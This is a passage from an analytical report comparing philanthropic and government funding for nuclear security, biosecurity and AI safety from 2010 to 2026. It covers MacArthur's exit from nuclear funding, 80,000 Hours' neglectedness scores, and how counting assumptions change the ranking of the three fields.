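Retellings have made a stronger claim than Ord's. *Longtermism*, an online digest of a Wikipedia article, compares the world's spending on its survival with ice cream sales in the United States alone, which it gives only as "billions". With survival spending at $2.9 billion, that claim is far less secure than his.

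The digest also quotes Ord suggesting, as a first target, spending more on protecting the future than on ice cream, and then deciding where to go next. Raising spending from $2.9 billion to that target of $60 billion would take more than four doublings. The last doubling would cost about $30 billion a year and, if returns are logarithmic, achieve no more than the first. According to Muehlhauser, AI safety was already short of grantmakers at a small fraction of that sum.

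## Nuclear security estimates, from government budgets to private donors

Governments supply nearly all the money in nuclear security, as they do in biosecurity, but most of it pays for weapons. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 28 No. 25* cites a disarmament campaign's estimate that the world spent $91.4 billion on nuclear arms in 2023, more than half of it in the United States. A neglectedness estimate should include only spending that makes nuclear war less likely or less destructive. Published estimates of such spending range from about $30 million a year for private donors alone to $10 billion or more for all sources.

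### The $10 billion guess

The early 80,000 Hours profile of nuclear security estimated worldwide spending on preventing nuclear war at $10 billion a year or more, then reduced this to $1–10 billion after adjusting for quality. According to a footnote, much of the money protects one country or gives it an advantage over another, and much is spent on stopping new countries from acquiring weapons, which has little to do with a war involving hundreds of warheads.

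The June 2024 rewrite, 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, lists some of the budgets behind its guess.

| Body | Annual budget | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | $25 billion | $19.8 billion for modernising weapons; $2.5 billion for nonproliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism |
| US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | $1 billion | Nuclear risks among other threats |
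| International Atomic Energy Agency, safety, security and verification | €200 million | Largely the safety of nuclear power |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | $125 million | Nuclear tests |
| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | $10 million | Nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons |
| US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance | $8 million | Arms control |

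From these budgets, 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. But if only the $2.5 billion of the NNSA's budget is counted, the listed items total just under $4 billion, including work on reactor safety and other kinds of weapon. The other $6 billion would have to come from other governments or from part of the weapons budget. 80,000 Hours suspects that China and Russia each spend less than the United States, though perhaps not much less, but it gives no figure because their finances are too opaque.

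The smallest item, the arms control bureau's budget, is also doubtful. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge has cited a figure of $31.2 million for fiscal 2013, four times the one in the profile. The difference hardly affects a $10 billion total, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks only arms control spending should count.

### Why 80,000 Hours keeps a tenth

80,000 Hours then discounts the $10 billion by 90%, to $1 billion. It reasons that governments concentrate on terrorism and proliferation, where the nuclear powers can agree, and do little to prevent a large war between those powers. It also doubts that strategy determines American military budgets. Jeffrey Lewis, a political scientist with a background in arms control, told 80,000 Hours that competition between the Navy, Army and Air Force influences them far more.

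In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, Ruhl (2023) gives a reason for discounting work on small attacks so steeply, arguing that the damage from nuclear war grows faster than the number of weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 to 140,000 people. A study that Ruhl cites estimates that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of that size would kill 27 million people directly, compared with 7 to 14 million if deaths rose in proportion to the number of bombs. The study estimates that the war could also starve more than 250 million. A programme that stops one terrorist bomb would therefore prevent only a tiny fraction of the harm that a large war would cause.

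Most of those deaths depend on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Scientists disagree about how severe it would be, and a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found much less cooling in the same scenario. Ruhl points out that halving the famine estimate would still leave more than 100 million people starving. But work on small threats can prevent large wars, for example if an attack by terrorists or a new nuclear state would draw in the great powers. These arguments support a substantial discount, but they don't show that it should be 90%. Keeping 5% would give $500 million and keeping 30% would give $3 billion, a difference of about 1.6 points on the old 80,000 Hours table.

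80,000 Hours says it is extremely uncertain about the $1 billion estimate, but supports it by noting that it is close to Gregory Lewis's quality-adjusted figure for preventing pandemics. Lewis's figure also depends on a judgement about what fraction of spending to count, so the similarity between the two is poor evidence that the fields are equally neglected.

The weapons budget is harder to classify than most health budgets, because a new missile could make nuclear war more likely. Some strategists argue that a larger and more varied arsenal deters attack, while critics fear that it encourages rivals to build more or to strike early. If modernisation reduces the risk even slightly, $19.8 billion a year is a large contribution, but if it increases the risk, some of the money spent on prevention only offsets the damage. 80,000 Hours says the effect is unclear and does not treat this spending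 as mainly aimed at reducing risk.

80,000 Hours estimates the workforce by dividing $1 billion by a salary of $50,000, which gives 20,000 people. It acknowledges that this method is crude. The method also leaves out overheads, so $1 billion supports fewer people. The Arms Control Association, a small American advocacy group, employed the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff on a budget of $1.6 million in 2021, or about $139,000 each. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about 7,200 people. The 20,000 figure is also not a headcount, because the $1 billion was discounted from $10 billion. Dividing the full $10 billion by $50,000 gives 200,000 people, most of them doing work that 80,000 Hours considers largely irrelevant.

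Far fewer people work on nuclear security outside government. 80,000 Hours counts about 70 staff at three of the largest non-governmental groups (the Arms Control Association, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and Ploughshares Fund) and guesses that another 30 people in the effective altruism movement work on the problem. It does not estimate total staff across all such groups. It also reports that about 40% of NNSA employees are eligible for retirement, so newcomers may find more openings than they would expect from a total of 20,000.

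### What private donors gave before 2021

*Nuclear security* (2013), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts private funding at $31 million a year for 2010–2012, an early estimate taken from a report that consultants wrote for the Hewlett Foundation. The MacArthur Foundation gave $8.5 million in 2012, Carnegie Corporation of New York $6.5 million, Ploughshares Fund $5 million, Hewlett $4 million and the Sloan Foundation $3 million. These five supplied 87% of the total. Most of the money paid for policy research and postgraduate education in the United States, with some for advocacy and for unofficial talks between experts and officials from rival countries.

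The $31 million leaves out most of the budget of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. It spent $14 million in 2012 and got most of its money from sources other than foundations. Adding that $14 million would raise the total by 45%. However, adding up funders' budgets may count some dollars twice, because Ploughshares raises money from other donors before making grants.

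Most later figures come from the *Peace and Security Funding Index*, which sorts foundation grants by subject. It is produced by Candid, which collects data on foundations, and the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists the index's annual totals.

| Year | Funding for nuclear issues, $ million |
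|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

Funding fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021. MacArthur's departure cannot explain most of the drop, because the total had already fallen to $33.5 million in 2020 and MacArthur decided to leave only at the end of that year. Large multiyear grants probably explain part of the peak.

The 2018 figure is also uncertain. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, published in 2022, gives the same index's total for 2018 as only $51.9 million. Both figures can be checked against Ruhl's estimate for Founders Pledge that philanthropic funding averaged about $47 million a year for 2014–2020, or $329 million in all. Subtracting Manifold's totals for 2016–2020 leaves only about $22 million a year for 2014 and 2015, well below GiveWell's figure for 2010–2012. Using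 $51.9 million for 2018 instead leaves about $38 million a year, which is more plausible.

Government money may account for the discrepancy. The index covers private foundations, public charities and community foundations, but the online map that accompanies it also includes grants from the US government. According to Ruhl, the largest grant under "nuclear issues" came from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a former US government agency, and paid for storing spent nuclear fuel in Maryland. It was neither philanthropy nor an effort to prevent nuclear war. Manifold's question relies on the map, so its totals could include such grants if whoever compiled them did not filter them out.

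The same mixture of government and private money affects an easily repeated statistic. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (2022), a Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion article by two staff members of the Peace and Security Funders Group, reports that less than 1% of peace and security funding in 2021 went to nuclear issues. But Candid and the Funders Group have put all foundation grants for peace and security at about $400 million (1.2% of nearly $33 billion), and nuclear funding of $27.2 million would be about 7% of that. The lower percentage makes sense only if the total includes government aid, so it doesn't describe how foundations divide their money.

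### Why MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation had supported nuclear work for about four decades. Its *Nuclear Challenges* reports $460 million in grants over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020 for a "Big Bet", the foundation's name for a time-limited programme with an ambitious goal. This one aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate stockpiles of it. The foundation hoped for a negotiated agreement on such material by 2030.

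MacArthur's grant programme ran at a bad time, as relations between the nuclear powers were worsening and the United States withdrew in 2018 from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. In 2020 the consultancy ORS Impact evaluated the grant programme for MacArthur. It found that grantees had developed credible policies, contributed to small reductions in nuclear material and helped keep diplomatic channels open, but it saw no "line-of-sight" from the grants to the programme's goals.

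MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear security, according to *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, by two of its programme officers, Kalionzes and Schlater. It set aside a final $30 million, known as the capstone, for 2021–2023. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that 28 organisations had received $21.3 million of this by early 2022. The foundation chose its last grants in June 2022, scheduled the final payments for the end of 2023 and expected the projects to close by mid-2024.

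Grantees questioned MacArthur's reasoning. In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association asked why MacArthur did not choose a more achievable goal when it concluded the original was out of reach. The association had a financial reason to object, since MacArthur supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget. But the evaluators had warned against using their findings to judge the wider nuclear field or the grantees' work in general.

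People close to the field give more weight to changes inside the foundation. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says a new president reviewed the foundation's priorities just as its lead nuclear officer left for another job. Nobody senior remained to defend the programme, and the foundation moved towards climate and social justice. Ruhl also attributes the exit to internal politics and shifting priorities. Neither worked at MacArthur, and Rohlfing's organisation was one of its largest grantees. But their account explains why the foundation ended all its nuclear work when the evaluation had criticised only one strategy.

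MacArthur's reason for leaving affects how a new donor should interpret the fall in funding. If it left because grants achieved little, the field is less crowded but also less promising. If it left for internal reasons, it probably abandoned some good projects that another donor could take over. A researcher at SoGive, a group that advises donors, interviewed experts at the time and found that most saw an opportunity of this kind, though many of them worked for organisations that needed the money. A minority thought some "creative destruction" might help. Ruhl partly agreed, and saw a chance to redirect the field from nonproliferation towards preventing war between great powers.

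### From a $5 million gap to half the field

Estimates of the loss differ because they use different years, totals and assumptions about who would replace MacArthur. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022), written by the head of the Funders Group, gives the smallest estimate. MacArthur had averaged $15 million a year in 2014–2020, and Longview expected to give $10 million, so the shortfall after 2023 would be $5 million. The table compares this with the other estimates. Asterisks mark figures calculated from published shares and totals.

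| Account | MacArthur's funding or the fall | Field total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma, after expected replacement by Longview | $5 million | $47 million | 11%* |
| 80,000 Hours, fall to $35 million | $15 million* | $50 million | 30%* |
| Ruhl, 2014–2020 average | $15 million | $47 million | 32% |
| Todd, fall to $30 million | $20 million* | $50 million | 40%* |
| ORS Impact | $36 million* | $81 million | 45% |
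| Funding index, 2018 | $28 million* | $51.9 million | 54% |
| Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2021 | $16 million* | $27.2 million | Nearly 60% |

The claims that MacArthur supplied about half the field's money come from years or datasets in which its grants were unusually large. Its $100 million over six years averages about $17 million a year, far below the $28 million or $36 million that the ORS Impact and 2018 shares imply. The 2021 share is also high because MacArthur awarded most of its capstone that year, while the rest of the field gave only about $11 million. The best-supported estimate of the loss is about a third of the field's funding in a typical year.

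Toma's forecast of a $5 million gap was reasonable in June 2022, when Longview expected about $10 million a year from the FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed that November. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, reports that Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Replacing the expected $10 million with that amount raises the gap in Toma's calculation to $14.5 million. Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap, because it had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity.

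Todd illustrated the loss with a comparison that 80,000 Hours also uses. The film *Oppenheimer* cost about $100 million to make, more than three times the $30 million a year that private donors were giving to reduce nuclear risk. Like Toby Ord's comparison with a McDonald's restaurant, this is accurate for the narrow total it uses, but it compares a one-time cost with annual giving. Donors would spend as much as the film cost in a little over three years. Governments' adjusted spending of $1 billion a year is about ten times the film's cost.

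### New funders since 2023

The $30 million in the 2024 profile appears to be the latest published estimate of annual philanthropic funding. The figure is rounded, and the profile's text also gives $35 million. For 2021, the last year in Manifold's list, Ruhl has used $32.1 million instead of $27.2 million. Since then, several funders have announced new money, but no one has published a total for the field.

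The largest remaining private funder is Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that gives some of its grants to the Carnegie Endowment, a separate think tank. The foundation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million. Carnegie Corporation promised up to $4 million over two years, and the rest was to come from Founders Pledge, Longview, the peace foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Even if the other members spent their $6.2 million in a single year, they would replace only about 40% of MacArthur's average annual giving.

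Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the consortium received nearly 500 applications and its members awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. The grants support work including research on deterrence, dialogue between China and the West, and ways to verify a ban on nuclear weapons in space. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the proposals the members considered promising totaled over $68 million, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount. The members' judgment is more direct evidence of unfunded opportunities than a low spending total, though it does not establish how much the proposals would reduce the risk.

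In January 2026 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, joined the consortium, which held a second call for proposals in May. Carnegie Corporation of New York also makes its own grants. *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) covers seven projects on new technologies, and *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) covers 20 organisations.

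Adding these announcements together would count some money twice, because eight of the 20 grants in the $8.2 million also appear in the consortium's $5.44 million. Carnegie alone funded one of the eight, worth $450,000, and it had pledged at most $4 million to the consortium. The overlap is therefore between $450,000 and $4 million, and the three sets of awards total $12.9–16.4 million. The awards came within four months, but many may fund more than a year's work, and the total omits anything the other funders gave separately. It shows that the field still has substantial support, but not that annual funding has recovered to $47 million.

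### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo, a researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in reply to Todd that the fall in philanthropy makes little difference. Grilo treated the ends of the early 80,000 Hours range, $1–10 billion, as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which gives a mean of $4.04 billion. Founders Pledge's $47 million figure for private funding is 1.16% of that mean, so even losing every private donor would barely change the total.

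Under the logarithmic formula, the effect of losing MacArthur's $15 million depends heavily on which total is used. If nobody replaced the money, the value of the next dollar would rise by 0.4% with Grilo's total of $4.04 billion, by 1.5% with the $1 billion that 80,000 Hours adopted a month later, and by 47% if only the $47 million from private donors is counted.

Ruhl objected in another discussion that the government total is misleading. It probably includes reactor safety, security for nuclear materials and perhaps some weapons maintenance, much of it only loosely connected to preventing nuclear war. Ruhl compared this to adding spending on AI ethics to spending on building more capable AI, then concluding that AI safety is not neglected. Ruhl thought it would be better to add up spending by the relevant parts of the State Department and a few defence agencies, and that this would give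 a much lower figure.

Grilo answered that most of these programmes do help, because war is more likely when more countries have nuclear weapons, bombs require fissile material, and faulty systems can cause accidents. Grilo also pointed out that 80,000 Hours had meant its range to cover only the prevention of nuclear war. This second reply is strong. The $1–10 billion range was already discounted from $10 billion or more, so reducing it again for the same reason would count the objection twice. But nobody calculated the original discount, so Ruhl could still argue that it was too small. Even Ruhl's method would leave the total above the level of philanthropy, since the Defense Threat Reduction Agency alone has a budget of about $1 billion, although some of that funds work on other weapons.

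Todd accepted that a full account should include governments, and on that basis judged nuclear security about as neglected as biosecurity. Todd argued for also looking at philanthropy separately, because some work needs private money. Few governments would pay outsiders to lobby against their own nuclear policies, and proposals for several countries may be more credible if none of them paid for the research. George Perkovich, then at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar distinction in an interview with GiveWell. Perkovich thought governments were already dealing well with nuclear terrorism, leaving little for outside groups to do, and that philanthropy probably had the most scope in preventing nuclear war.

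The effect of MacArthur's exit depends on whether government programmes can do the work that donors supported. Grilo's 1% is the relevant share for work they can do. The smaller total is appropriate for the rest, but an analyst who uses it must also count only the part of the risk that donors can affect. Applying the 47% increase to the whole danger of nuclear war would combine a narrow spending figure with a broad estimate of scale.

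Large government budgets can make private grants more valuable, because a donor who influences a budget of billions may achieve more than one who adds to it directly. The logarithmic formula does not account for this. For example, MacArthur supported research that helped lead to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. But this is a celebrated success, and MacArthur's later $100 million programme shows that large grants can also fail to influence governments.

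Grilo would rather estimate what particular projects achieve than rely on spending totals. Ruhl has calculated that doubling philanthropic funding from its 2021 level of $32.1 million would save a life for about $1,550, roughly a third of the $5,000 that Grilo uses for GiveWell's recommended charities. Such an estimate is more directly relevant to a donor's decision, but it requires a figure for how much the extra money would reduce the risk. Ruhl's guide emphasises that experts do not know how likely nuclear war is, how bad it would be or which measures prevent it. Todd therefore considers comparisons between whole fields more robust, and more useful to people who will spend years building expertise and whose best projects may change in that time.

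## The three fields on common scales, 2013 to 2026

In the early 2010s private donors gave nuclear security about $31 million a year, while the whole field of AI safety spent less than $2 million in 2014. Funders expected to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly 60 times the latest estimate for nuclear security. Biosecurity is harder to compare because its total depends on whether the count includes foundations' general spending on infectious disease.

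### Philanthropic spending

The table gives the published figures in millions of dollars, with blanks where there is no usable estimate. The AI figures for 2023, 2025 and 2026 are sums of individual funders' totals, and the 2023 sum covers only the three funders named earlier. The biosecurity figure covers only work on catastrophic risks and is an annual average for roughly 2020–2023. Asterisks mark ratios that use the 2024 nuclear figure.

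| Year | AI safety | Nuclear | Biosecurity | AI ÷ nuclear | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | | 31 | | | GiveWell |
| 2014 | 1.75 | | | | Farquhar |
| 2015 | 3.28 | | | | Farquhar |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 45.9 | | 0.14 | Farquhar; Manifold |
| 2017 | 9 | 72.9 | | 0.12 | Wiblin; Manifold |
| 2018 | | 83.7 | | | Manifold |
| 2019 | 40 | 49.8 | | 0.80 | Todd; Manifold |
| 2020 | 50 | 33.5 | | 1.5 | Hilton; Manifold |
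| 2021 | | 27.2 | | | Manifold |
| 2023 | 80 | | 38 | | McAleese; forum analyst |
| 2024 | 111 | 30 | | 3.7 | McAleese; 80,000 Hours |
| 2025 | 566 | | | 19* | Manifund |
| 2026 (expected) | 1,852 | | | 62* | Manifund |

The AI column mixes several definitions. The figures up to 2017 include company safety teams, those for 2019 and 2020 cover only donors connected with effective altruism, and the later ones count grants when funders award them. These differences are too small to explain the overall change. In 2016, for example, nuclear security had seven times as much money as AI safety, and excluding company teams from the AI figure would raise the ratio to about nine.

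The expected total for 2026 fell only 4% between the November edition of the digest and the summer edition from Manifund, whose entries add up to $1.78 billion. This stability is partly luck, because the addition of Astralis and increases for several smaller funders offset the cut to Longview's figure.

Even large errors in these estimates would leave AI safety funding well ahead of nuclear security funding. Toma expected nuclear philanthropy to settle at about $42 million a year after MacArthur left, which would make the 2026 ratio 44 instead of 62. The $852 million from AI funders other than Coefficient Giving is still 28 times the nuclear total. Coefficient Giving's single $160 million grant to Resolution is more than five years of nuclear philanthropy at the 2024 rate.

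Most of the growth comes from donors who were already giving. In an early edition of the digest, Manifund noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had long supported AI safety, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. Much of the increase could therefore disappear if a few donors stopped giving, just as MacArthur's exit cut nuclear funding by about a third.

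Adding up past years gives a similar picture. Manifund's Trace database tracks $3.5 billion in AI safety funding, with dated grants going back to 2007. At the 2014–2020 average of $47 million a year, nuclear donors would take about 75 years to give that much. Efforts to prevent nuclear war are roughly that old, so private donors may have put as much into AI safety in two decades as into nuclear security in its whole history. This comparison is very rough because it ignores inflation, nuclear donors may have given more during the Cold War, and Trace contains many estimates. But it weakens the usual assumption that AI safety, as the younger field, must look more neglected on a cumulative count, which is probably no longer true for private money.

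### When AI safety passed nuclear security

In the table's figures, AI safety overtook nuclear security in annual funding in 2020. This was probably before the rapid growth of interest in AI safety, which 80,000 Hours dates to 2023. Between 2017 and 2020, annual funding for AI safety rose by $41 million and annual funding for nuclear security fell by $39 million, so the fall in nuclear security funding contributed almost as much to the change as the rise in AI safety funding.

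The $40 million AI figure for 2019 is based on average grants over 2017–2019, so a nuclear average for the same three years is a fairer comparison. The totals from Manifold average $69 million, much of it from the disputed figure for 2018. Besides the two totals already mentioned, $83.7 million and $51.9 million, Carnegie Corporation reports a total of $37 million from the same index in an article about donors in the field.

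These differences are too large to come from rounding. According to Carnegie Corporation, nuclear issues ranked second in the 2018 index, behind $46 million for general support for stable societies. Either of the higher figures would have put them first. Grants that foundations reported late could explain some of the difference, and government grants in the online map could explain more. But even with the $37 million figure, nuclear funding averaged $53 million for 2017–2019, so nuclear security was still ahead in the late 2010s.

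AI safety's lead in 2020 is less certain. If Hilton's $50 million is Todd's $40 million for 2019 plus some growth, the $40 million would still exceed the nuclear total of $33.5 million. But removing the OpenAI grant from Todd's average would leave about $30 million, slightly less than nuclear security received. The nuclear figure could also be too low. Foundation data for 2012 left out most of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's $14 million budget, and if the 2020 data have a similar gap, the two fields were almost equal.

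The best single estimate for when AI safety funding overtook nuclear philanthropy is therefore 2020, though 2021 or 2022 is possible. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund alone awarded about $32 million to AI safety, more than the $27.2 million that Manifold lists for all nuclear philanthropy in 2021, though some of the FTX money may never have arrived. AI safety funding was almost certainly larger by 2023, when three AI funders together gave $80 million and nuclear philanthropy had fallen to around $30–35 million.

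### Where biosecurity fits

There is only one detailed estimate of philanthropic spending on catastrophic biological risks, so we can't tell when AI safety funding overtook it. AI safety had about twice as much money as biosecurity in 2023, and would have 49 times as much in 2026 if biosecurity funding had stayed at $38 million. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that probably less than $100 million goes to the work that would best reduce the worst biological risks, such as research on the dangers of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). Even if biosecurity funding were $100 million, AI safety would have about 19 times as much.

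The result is very different if all foundation spending on biosecurity counts, which is about $1 billion. On that measure, AI safety has only just moved ahead. It received about a ninth of that amount in 2024 and is on course to receive nearly twice that amount in 2026.

Biosecurity funding has probably grown since 2023 too, and some of the new money may be counted as AI funding. Muehlhauser described Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 as AI funding, but Manifund, in its profile of the funder, describes the same amount as money for catastrophic risks. If a tenth of it went to biosecurity, the biosecurity total would rise from $38 million to $138 million, the AI total would fall to about $1.75 billion, and the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would drop from 49 to 13. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants may also include biosecurity money counted as AI funding. If a quarter of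 the $130 million announced in June went to biosecurity, it would nearly double the $38 million total.

Moving this money would not change which field is larger, but it could matter a lot to a donor choosing between them. Under logarithmic returns, a ratio of 49 implies almost four times the advantage of a ratio of 13.

### The totals 80,000 Hours used

80,000 Hours based its scores on more than philanthropy, and its totals for biosecurity and nuclear security are mostly discounted government spending. The second table lists its main totals, in millions of dollars, by year of publication. The last row gives the sum from Manifund for comparison. The scores come from the money column of the 80,000 Hours points table, where a lower score means a less neglected field.

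| Year | AI safety | AI score | Biosecurity | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 8.0 | | |
| 2020 | | | 1,000 | |
| 2022 | 50 | 6.6 | | |
| 2024 | | | | 1,000 |
| 2026, career guide | 1,000 | 4.0 | 10,000 | |
| 2026, sum of funders | 1,852 | 3.5 | | |

Biosecurity and nuclear security both score 4, at $1 billion each. In 2017 AI safety therefore scored 4 points higher, meaning it was 100 times more neglected. The $50 million figure published in 2022 reduced that difference to 2.6 points, and by 2026 AI safety scored half a point lower than the other two fields.

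80,000 Hours required a 4-point margin for reasonable confidence in a ranking. In 2017, AI safety could lead the other two fields by that much on neglectedness alone. The 2022 estimate of AI safety funding was already too high for this, four years before funding reached $1 billion. From then on, ranking AI safety above the other two with reasonable confidence also required an advantage in scale or solvability.

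The 2026 sum may overstate the year's spending because it includes plans and multi-year commitments. The most cautious version computed earlier is about $1.34 billion. Spreading Coefficient Giving's commitments over two years lowers that to $1.01 billion, almost exactly level with the other two fields. Adding government institutes and company safety teams would raise it.

So the AI total equals or exceeds the other two if all of it counts. Counting all of it is a generous measure of AI safety's resources, because the other two totals were discounted.

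80,000 Hours has also raised its figure. A chart in the August 2026 version of its career guide lists annual spending of $1.7 trillion on American welfare, $100 billion on climate change, $10 billion on catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion on AI alignment and control. The last three are order-of-magnitude estimates of government and grant funding. The Manifund sum is above $1 billion but rounds to it to the nearest order of magnitude, and it covers a broader field than alignment and control.

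The guide's AI figure is 100 times the one from 2017, but AI still looks ten times more neglected than pandemics because the pandemic figure has also risen. 80,000 Hours deliberately chose a high estimate for both problems. For pandemics, it uses the top of a $1–10 billion range that it attributes to Gregory Lewis. Its pandemic profile, however, gives Lewis's estimate as about $1 billion, which would make the two bars on the chart the same height.

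AI safety looks more neglected when measured by headcount than by money. Around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, according to the 80,000 Hours career guide, which gives a score of 6. For nuclear risk, 80,000 Hours derived a figure of 20,000 people, which gives a score of 3.4. However, 80,000 Hours uses each field's lowest score, which is 3.5 for AI safety (based on money) and 3.4 for nuclear security (based on staff), so the two are practically tied.

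Better counts of people may already exist. Todd told a reader that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) but had not published them. Todd was fairly confident that thousands of people worked on misalignment, not tens of thousands. If the number were 3,000, AI's staff score would be 5, still higher than its score for money.

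### What 80,000 Hours still says

Some of the comparisons on the 80,000 Hours site have not kept up with this growth. On 7 September 2026, its nuclear profile still put philanthropic spending on AI at "at least $50 million". This is technically true, but spending was 11 times that amount in 2025 and is expected to be 37 times that amount in 2026. The profile also still listed New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, as due to expire in February 2026, although that date had passed seven months earlier.

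The 80,000 Hours profile points out that nuclear security receives less philanthropic money than AI, which makes it the more neglected of the two for a private donor. After adding government spending, the profile concludes that nuclear risk is "probably less neglected than reducing risks from AI". That conclusion followed from comparing $1 billion for nuclear security with $50 million for AI, but it does not follow if the AI figure is the total expected for 2026.

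The pandemic profile is more recent, since it includes American biodefence spending for 2026. In the June version, 80,000 Hours says that AI safety and governance have become somewhat less neglected since 2023, but calls them "still relatively neglected compared to the field of biosecurity" and counts this as a reason to work on AI. The claim is correct for the field as a whole, since even $1.85 billion is only 1.4% of the $130 billion cited in the same profile. It is doubtful for work on the worst pandemics, since Lewis's $1 billion, in the profile's notes, is about half the AI total.

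Another comparison has held up better. 80,000 Hours writes in its career guide that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health. The AI total for 2026 is 0.6% of the $300 billion that its framework article gives for global health.

None of these articles gives a new ranking of the three fields. 80,000 Hours has replaced some of the totals but kept the comparative statements. It also no longer publishes scores, so one factor can change without visibly changing the ranking. In a 2024 comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, Todd judged nuclear security about as neglected as biosecurity once governments were included, but did not revise AI's position.

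Meanwhile, AI has risen in 80,000 Hours' overall ranking even though it has become less neglected. In its first list of pressing problems, published in 2014, global catastrophic risks came third as a group, with biological risks among the most pressing in that group. By August 2026 its top three were loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics, which it considered nearly tied. The group below included great power conflict, but nuclear war was not named in either group. Neglectedness cannot explain AI's rise, which would make sense if 80,000 Hours now thinks the risk is larger or closer than it did in 2014.

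80,000 Hours has also started to compare narrower problems. According to its career guide, only tens of people focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, and only a handful on how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. A field of thirty people would score 9 on the old staff scale, higher than AI safety as a whole scored in 2017. These problems may well be neglected, but we cannot yet confirm this from the funding data, because Manifund does not divide its totals by type of AI risk.

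## Which assumptions decide the ranking

By the 2026 totals, AI safety is the least neglected of the three fields. Funders expect to give it about $1.85 billion, while the quality-adjusted estimates for nuclear risk and for the worst pandemics are $1 billion each. That order depends on choices about what to count. The table changes one choice at a time and keeps the other figures the same. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and asterisks mark calculated totals.

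| Assumption | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear | Order, most neglected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1,852* | 1,000 | 1,000 | Biosecurity and nuclear tied, then AI |
| AI total cut by 90% | 185* | 1,000 | 1,000 | AI, then the other two tied |
| No discount for any field | 1,852* | 130,000 | 10,000 | AI, nuclear, biosecurity |
| Private money only | 1,852* | over 150 | 30 | Nuclear, biosecurity, AI |
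| Companies and governments added to AI | 2,091* | 1,000 | 1,000 | Biosecurity and nuclear tied, then AI |
| Nuclear limited to war between nuclear powers | 1,852* | 1,000 | 170–200* | Nuclear, biosecurity, AI |

AI safety ranks first only in the two rows where the fields are treated alike on quality, with either all of them discounted or none.

### How much of each total to count

80,000 Hours cut its nuclear estimate by 90% to account for poor targeting, and Lewis discounted biosecurity spending too. The AI total has had no such cut, although some of that money also does not address the worst risks. The OpenAI Foundation's grants cover the effects of AI on young people, and Macroscopic's budget includes animal welfare. Grants meant for safety can also go wrong, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* called Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to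 OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

The same 90% cut would leave AI safety with $185 million, making it 5.4 times more neglected than the other two fields. That is a lead of 1.5 points on the old 80,000 Hours points table, less than the 4 points that 80,000 Hours wanted before it trusted a ranking.

AI safety is the most neglected of the three fields if less than 54% of the AI money counts, and the least neglected if more does. This break-even point rises to 75% with the cautious AI total of $1.34 billion. It rises to 99% if Coefficient Giving's commitments are also spread over two years, so almost any discount would then make AI safety the most neglected.

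One way to estimate the fraction is by headcount. About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, according to the 80,000 Hours career guide, and 80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand work on major AI risks of all kinds. If the larger group numbers 3,000 and spending is proportional to headcount, about a third of the total, or $617 million, goes to alignment and control. AI would then rank first. But counting only this money narrows the problem to loss of control, so an analyst would also have to leave other AI risks out of the scale estimate.

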